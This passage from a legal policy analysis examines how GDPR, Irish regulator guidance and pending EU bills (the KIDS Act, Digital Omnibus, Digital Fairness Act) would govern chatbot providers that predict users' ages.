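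The Irish authority was one of the lead drafters of the EDPB's statement on age assurance, which it welcomed for protecting children's well-being while complying with data protection principles (Data Protection Commission (2025)). The statement warns against using age checks to profile people, and the authority would find it awkward to ignore that warning. In October 2025 it also set out a common approach with the Irish media regulator, which supervises smaller platforms under the DSA. Data Protection Commission and Coimisiún na Meán's *Joint Statement on Children* (2025) commits the two to advancing both children's safety and the protection of their data, so a provider is unlikely to succeed in playing one regulator off against the other.

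The Data Protection Commission does much of its work on AI out of public view. Its September 2026 report on supervising AI describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss a product with the Commission before launch. The aim is to find serious risks early and influence the design. OpenAI may have discussed age prediction in this way, which could explain the delay "to account for regional requirements", but neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said so.

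The almost 70-page report discusses children and automated decisions separately near its end, giving about two pages to children and one to automated decisions. It covers engagements from 2021 to 2025, and OpenAI launched age prediction the month after that period ended. On both topics, the report offers guidance based on advising companies. That guidance has less weight than a decision, which a company could appeal and a court could test, and a company cannot treat it as clearance for any particular system.

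The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) is less relevant here than it sounds. Several companies had planned to train AI models on emails and direct messages that their AI agents could access. The Commission told them that this would be "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and would not comply with the GDPR, and the companies committed not to do it. The Commission added that companies may train models on special category data only in full compliance with the GDPR.

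The statement is expressly limited to training and does not mention age. It would apply if a provider trained its age model on users' private emails. It does not settle whether the provider may train that model on conversations with its own chatbot, and it does not cover running the finished model on the 34-year-old's account to guess her age. The authority's concern for people who never agreed to anything could still apply to that use, because when she writes to the chatbot about her son's homework, the software that guesses her age also processes his data.

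## How would the EU laws now being negotiated change the answer?

Three bills before the EU legislature would affect a chatbot provider that guesses its users' ages. The EU KIDS Act would make protection the default for chatbot users whose age the provider has not established. The Digital Omnibus would loosen some GDPR rules for AI, and the Digital Fairness Act would address manipulative design for people of all ages.

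None of these proposals is law yet. The Parliament and the Council still have to settle their positions on the KIDS Act, according to *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen* (Meineck, 2026). They also have to negotiate a final text of the Omnibus.

### Which chatbots and which ages the KIDS Act covers

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç, writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. The Commission's proposal of 17 September, COM(2026) 681, would create one. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, the proposal defines both AI companions and general conversational chatbots, and would apply to any service that people in the EU can use, wherever the provider is based. It would protect everyone under 18.

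ChatGPT would almost certainly count as a general chatbot, and Replika as a companion. The homework app is harder to classify. A commercial firm could not use the bill's exemption for non-profit educational services, but an app that discusses only schoolwork may not count as "general".

The age tiers that made the headlines apply to social networks and video-sharing platforms:

- Children under 13 could not have their own account. Video platforms designed for young children could give them limited access through a parent's account, from the age of three.
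- For 13- and 14-year-olds, a parent could set up a restricted account, approve new contacts and allow at most an hour a day.
- From 15, teenagers could open an account themselves, with protections until they turn 18.

These tiers do not cover ordinary chatbots, so the 15-year-old in the running example could use one at any hour, as could a 13-year-old. A companion app on which users publish characters and find one another's creations might be covered, because it could count as a social network. *Vier unbequeme Fragen an den Kids Act* (Meineck, 2026) reports that the technology law professor Michael Veale reads the definition of a social network broadly enough to include Slack, Goodreads and Chess.com. Parliament may also want to extend the age limits. In 2025 its consumer protection committee called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well as social media, unless parents consent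 (European Parliament, *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*).

Accounts of the bill differ on whether it covers small providers. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, describes the requirements as binding only very large platforms. Dreyer, who goes through the bill article by article, mentions no such limit for chatbots and finds no exception for small services in the rules on account ages. A small companion app would be safer planning on Dreyer's reading. If Dreyer is right, the bill would cover a companion app run by a dozen people, which the DSA exempts.

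### Protection first, age later

Chapter III of the bill sets out the safety duties, which cover addictive design, safe settings, purchases, age-appropriate access and tools for parents, among other things. Every user would have these protections until an age check shows the provider that they are an adult (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*).

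At present, a provider can start both the 34-year-old and the 15-year-old in the adult version and then look for signs that either is a minor. Under the KIDS Act, both would start with the protections for minors, and the provider would need evidence of adulthood before removing them. OpenAI already does this when it doubts a user's age, but the bill may require more evidence of adulthood than OpenAI's software provides.

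How far the answer changes depends on Chapter V, which sets out when a provider must use age verification and when it may use other methods, such as age estimation. Meineck's examples are official documents for verification and a face scan for estimation. Neither Meineck nor Galissaire mentions prediction from behaviour. The EDPB's broad use of "estimation" could include such prediction, but Lueks and colleagues treat age inference as a separate method. A provider therefore cannot assume that permission to estimate ages covers analysing conversations.

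Under the bill's rules for existing social media accounts, a platform need not check an account holder's age if it can assume with "high certainty" that the person is over 15. According to Dreyer, the Commission's examples of evidence are the date the account was opened and a stored credit card. The bill thus accepts some inference from data the company already holds, but looking up an opening date reveals much less about a person than studying a year of conversations.

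An account's opening date would not yet help ChatGPT much to identify adults, even if lawmakers extended this exception to chatbots. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, so someone who signed up that day, on their 13th birthday, is now 17. The date alone could suggest that the oldest accounts belong to adults only from the end of November 2027, and only if no child under 13 had opened one.

Starting everyone in teen mode also changes the purpose of age prediction to finding adults who can be released from the restrictions. Suppose the service with a million accounts sets its software strictly enough to release only 1% of minors, and this setting releases 60% of adults. (Both figures are invented.) The service then releases 540,000 adults and, by mistake, 1,000 minors. The other 360,000 adults have to prove their age in another way if they want the adult version. At the median price of seven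 cents, their checks would cost €25,200, compared with €63,000 for checking all 900,000 adults.

Prediction would save the provider less than €38,000, though it would spare 540,000 people a check. But the software would profile everyone, including 100,000 minors whom the default settings already protect. The justification for profiling would therefore be weaker than it is today, when a minor the software misses may have no protection at all.

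Under the bill, data protection authorities would remain responsible for personal data, Galissaire notes, and the GDPR's purpose limitation principle would continue to restrict how providers reuse selfies, scores and age labels. If the 34-year-old proves her age to unlock a feature, the provider could not treat that proof as permission to build an advertising profile.

### How a legal duty would change the legal basis

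"Legal obligation" under Article 6(1)(c) GDPR is a disputed basis for estimating ages today, mainly because no article of the DSA expressly requires age verification, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification* points out.

The KIDS Act would largely remove the doubt for social networks. They would have six months from the date the law applies to find out which account holders are under 15, and would then have to deactivate every account whose holder's age they could not establish. Because this would be a legal duty, companies would not have to weigh their interests against each user's, and users could not object.

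For chatbots, by contrast, if the law requires protection by default, a provider can comply by giving everyone the protected version without checking anyone's age. An age check that only serves to remove the protections is then optional, so "legal obligation" is a poor legal basis for it. The provider could rely on that basis where Chapter V made a particular check mandatory, but only for a method that Chapter V accepts.

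Consent would work much better for the optional checks than it does now. At present the 15-year-old can refuse consent and stay in the adult version, which defeats the purpose of the check. Under the KIDS Act, a teenager who refused would stay in the protected version. The 34-year-old could decide whether to use an age token to get a calorie target. Her choice would be free enough if the protected version remained useful and she had more than one way to prove her age. It might not be free if the provider withheld ordinary health information from everyone who refused.

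Providers would find it harder to rely on legitimate interests to predict every user's age. The usual argument is that the provider must examine all accounts to find the minors. If every account started with the protections for minors, the provider's interest would mostly be in sparing adults the inconvenience of an age check, which carries less weight than child safety.

The same change affects automated decisions. If the law puts every new user in teen mode, no software has evaluated the 34-year-old, so she has nothing to challenge under Article 22 GDPR. The decision comes later, if software determines that she has not shown she is an adult and keeps her in teen mode. The KIDS Act could authorise such refusals, provided it contained the safeguards that the Court of Justice required in *SCHUFA*.

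A statutory duty must also be lawful itself. Article 6(3) GDPR requires the law that imposes it to pursue an aim in the public interest and be proportionate to that aim. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an entire EU directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications to help investigate serious crime. On 14 August 2026, France's Constitutional Council struck down a social media ban for under-15s. According to Inside Privacy, it found that the ban restricted free expression disproportionately and, separately, that the legislature had not provided the privacy safeguards that the resulting age checks required. That ruling does not bind the EU, but a user who challenged mandatory age checks under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights could make both arguments.

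### The Commission's case

The Commission argues that one age limit for the whole EU would replace diverging national rules, give companies legal certainty and protect children equally wherever they live (European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). The chatbot rules would also add certainty, because a provider would no longer need to work out whether its product resembles a search engine or a platform to know its duties to a 15-year-old.

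The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also presents the bill as reversing the burden of proof, so that "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design". LaCasse reports that companies would have to submit compliance plans, have new products audited independently and face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission would have to finish its investigations within 90 days. Even if investigations often ran late, this would be much faster than the two years the Irish authority needed for its TikTok inquiry.

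An expert panel backed by von der Leyen supported much of this in a July 2026 report, which recommended EU-wide social media restrictions for under-13s and safer design (Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*). The Commission then set the age limit for independent accounts at 15, above the panel's headline age of 13.

### What the European Data Protection Supervisor objects to

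The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Wojciech Wiewiórowski, strongly supports EU-wide rules to protect young people online, but his Opinion 36/2026 of 12 November asks lawmakers for fewer age checks and more safe features for everyone. The first objection in Meineck's summary is that the bill would in effect encourage age checks across many everyday services, including some that people need to take part in society. The EDPS wants lawmakers to examine which specific functions require a check.

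This advice suits chatbots well, because an age check for one risky feature affects far fewer adults than an age check for the whole account. If Chapter III attaches more protections to an entire chatbot, more adults will want to remove them, and providers will carry out more age checks.

He also warns that people can evade age checks with the Tor browser or a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location, and that a measure people often get around may create only an appearance of safety. The default settings partly solve this problem, because they still protect a 15-year-old who does nothing. But a teenager whose VPN makes them appear to be in the United States might get a version without the EU's defaults. A provider could try to prevent this by studying users' language, contacts and habits, but that would mean profiling them even more.

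The EDPS mainly argues that safe design without age checks, combined with parental tools, may be equally effective. Adults can also be vulnerable, for example because of old age or disability, and he fears that rules only for minors could unintentionally reduce everyone else's protection. A chatbot that encourages emotional dependence can also harm a lonely 34-year-old woman. If the law banned that practice for all users, the provider would not need to know her age, and she would not lose a protection by proving it. The argument is weaker for features meant only for adults, such as sexual role play.

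The EDPS's objection to the timetable may matter most for age prediction. He considers the technology immature and wants the duties to apply only once suitable tools are actually available throughout the EU. The Commission has asked member states to make the EU age verification app or an equivalent available by 31 December 2026 (European Commission's *Commission sets out common approach EU-wide age verification technologies*). If the KIDS Act applied before most adults could get an age token, they would have to choose between teen mode and a selfie or passport check. Providers would then press hard for permission to predict ages from behaviour, and lawmakers could encourage the profiling that tokens are meant to make unnecessary.

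Critics outside the institutions disagree about the remedy. Veale wants the Commission to withdraw the bill and rewrite it, for example to have authorities name the services it covers. The Commission prefers to start broadly and exempt types of services later. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, told Reuters that large collections of age data, identity credentials and records linking children to parents would attract criminals. The group has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but any design that stores such records centrally does carry this risk. Tokens that stay on the phone would avoid most of it.

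### What the Digital Omnibus would do to the GDPR

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The three changes below follow the wording of that proposal, and the Council and the Parliament can still rewrite or drop them.

The first change would add an exception to Article 9 allowing a company to process special category (sensitive) data while developing or operating an AI system, but only if the data are present despite its efforts to keep them out. The company would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would have to prevent the data from influencing the system's output or reaching anyone else.

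The new exception would help a provider that filters out messages about illness before predicting ages, because it would probably cover the filter itself. It would not let the provider use the 34-year-old's conversations about cancer as a clue to her age, because the age score is an output and the provider would be using the data deliberately. It also would not cover a suicide detector, whose purpose is to infer something about health.

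In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS supported the aim of this exception but asked for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout an AI system's life. Their concern is understandable, since "operation" could describe almost everything a chatbot does. A provider might call sensitive data incidental because it had never looked for a way to exclude them.

A separate exception would allow the use of biometric data to confirm someone's identity if that person alone controlled the data or the means of checking them. A phone that compared its owner's face with an identity document and shared only the result "over 18" might qualify. A company that did the comparison on its own servers, as Persona appears to, would still need explicit consent.

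The second change would reword Article 22 to list the cases in which companies may make significant automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to face them. The Court of Justice already reads the present text as a prohibition with exceptions, so this rewording alone would change little. The more important addition would let a company use an automated decision that was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

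That would help a provider that admits only adults, because it could let software reject applicants without explaining why no employee looked at the flagged accounts. The provider of a general chatbot would gain less, because it would still have to show that sorting users by age was necessary for the contract. The 34-year-old would keep her right to human intervention after the decision. The objection to the change is that companies would have less reason to have a person review the decision beforehand, when the mistake could still be prevented.

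The third change, a new Article 88c, would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI where the processing is necessary and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's. It singles out children as needing particular care. The EDPB and the EDPS considered the provision unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interests for AI in suitable cases. A provider could cite the new article to a regulator but would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests.

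Article 88c would also give people an unconditional right to object. If it covers age prediction, as its reference to operating an AI system suggests, the 34-year-old could tell the provider to stop predicting her age and would no longer have to explain that she discusses her cancer treatment with the chatbot. Every other user, including the 15-year-old, could also object, even though the change is meant to help AI companies.

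EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, argues that the package "in practice amounts to deregulation" and that the EU is weakening core safeguards while turning to restrictive technology to protect children (*How can the EU protect children online while dismantling the very rules*). This criticism applies more to the new contract rule than to the proposed right to object, which is stronger than the current one.

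### The Digital Fairness Act

By late November 2026 the Commission had also proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to protect people of every age online. Meineck considers its rules comparatively weak. In September, before it was published, Galissaire expected it to address many of the design practices that the KIDS Act targets. The act matters indirectly for profiling. If it banned companion apps from using guilt to keep people talking, for instance, the ban would apply to both the 34-year-old and the 15-year-old, so providers would not need to estimate anyone's age to comply.

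### The two users under each law

| | Law as it stands | With the KIDS Act | With the Omnibus, as first proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15-year-old with a false birth date starts in | The adult version, unless the provider is cautious | The protected version | No change |
| The 34-year-old starts in | Whichever version the provider chooses | The protected version, until the provider establishes her age | No change |
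| Most likely basis for an age check | Legitimate interests | Consent, or legal obligation where a check is mandatory | Legitimate interests, with express support for AI |
| She can stop age prediction by | Objecting on personal grounds | Refusing or withdrawing consent, if the provider relies on it | Objecting without giving a reason |
| Her messages about cancer | Need an Article 9 exception | Still need one | Exempt if incidental, but not as a clue to her age |

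The two main bills, the Omnibus and the KIDS Act, would work better together than the Omnibus would alone. Under the Omnibus alone, a 15-year-old in the adult version could object to age prediction and stay there, and the provider could no longer detect that the user was a minor. If the KIDS Act also applied, the same objection would leave the teenager in the protected version. The 34-year-old could also object, show an age token when she wanted a calorie target, and keep her conversations out of the age check.
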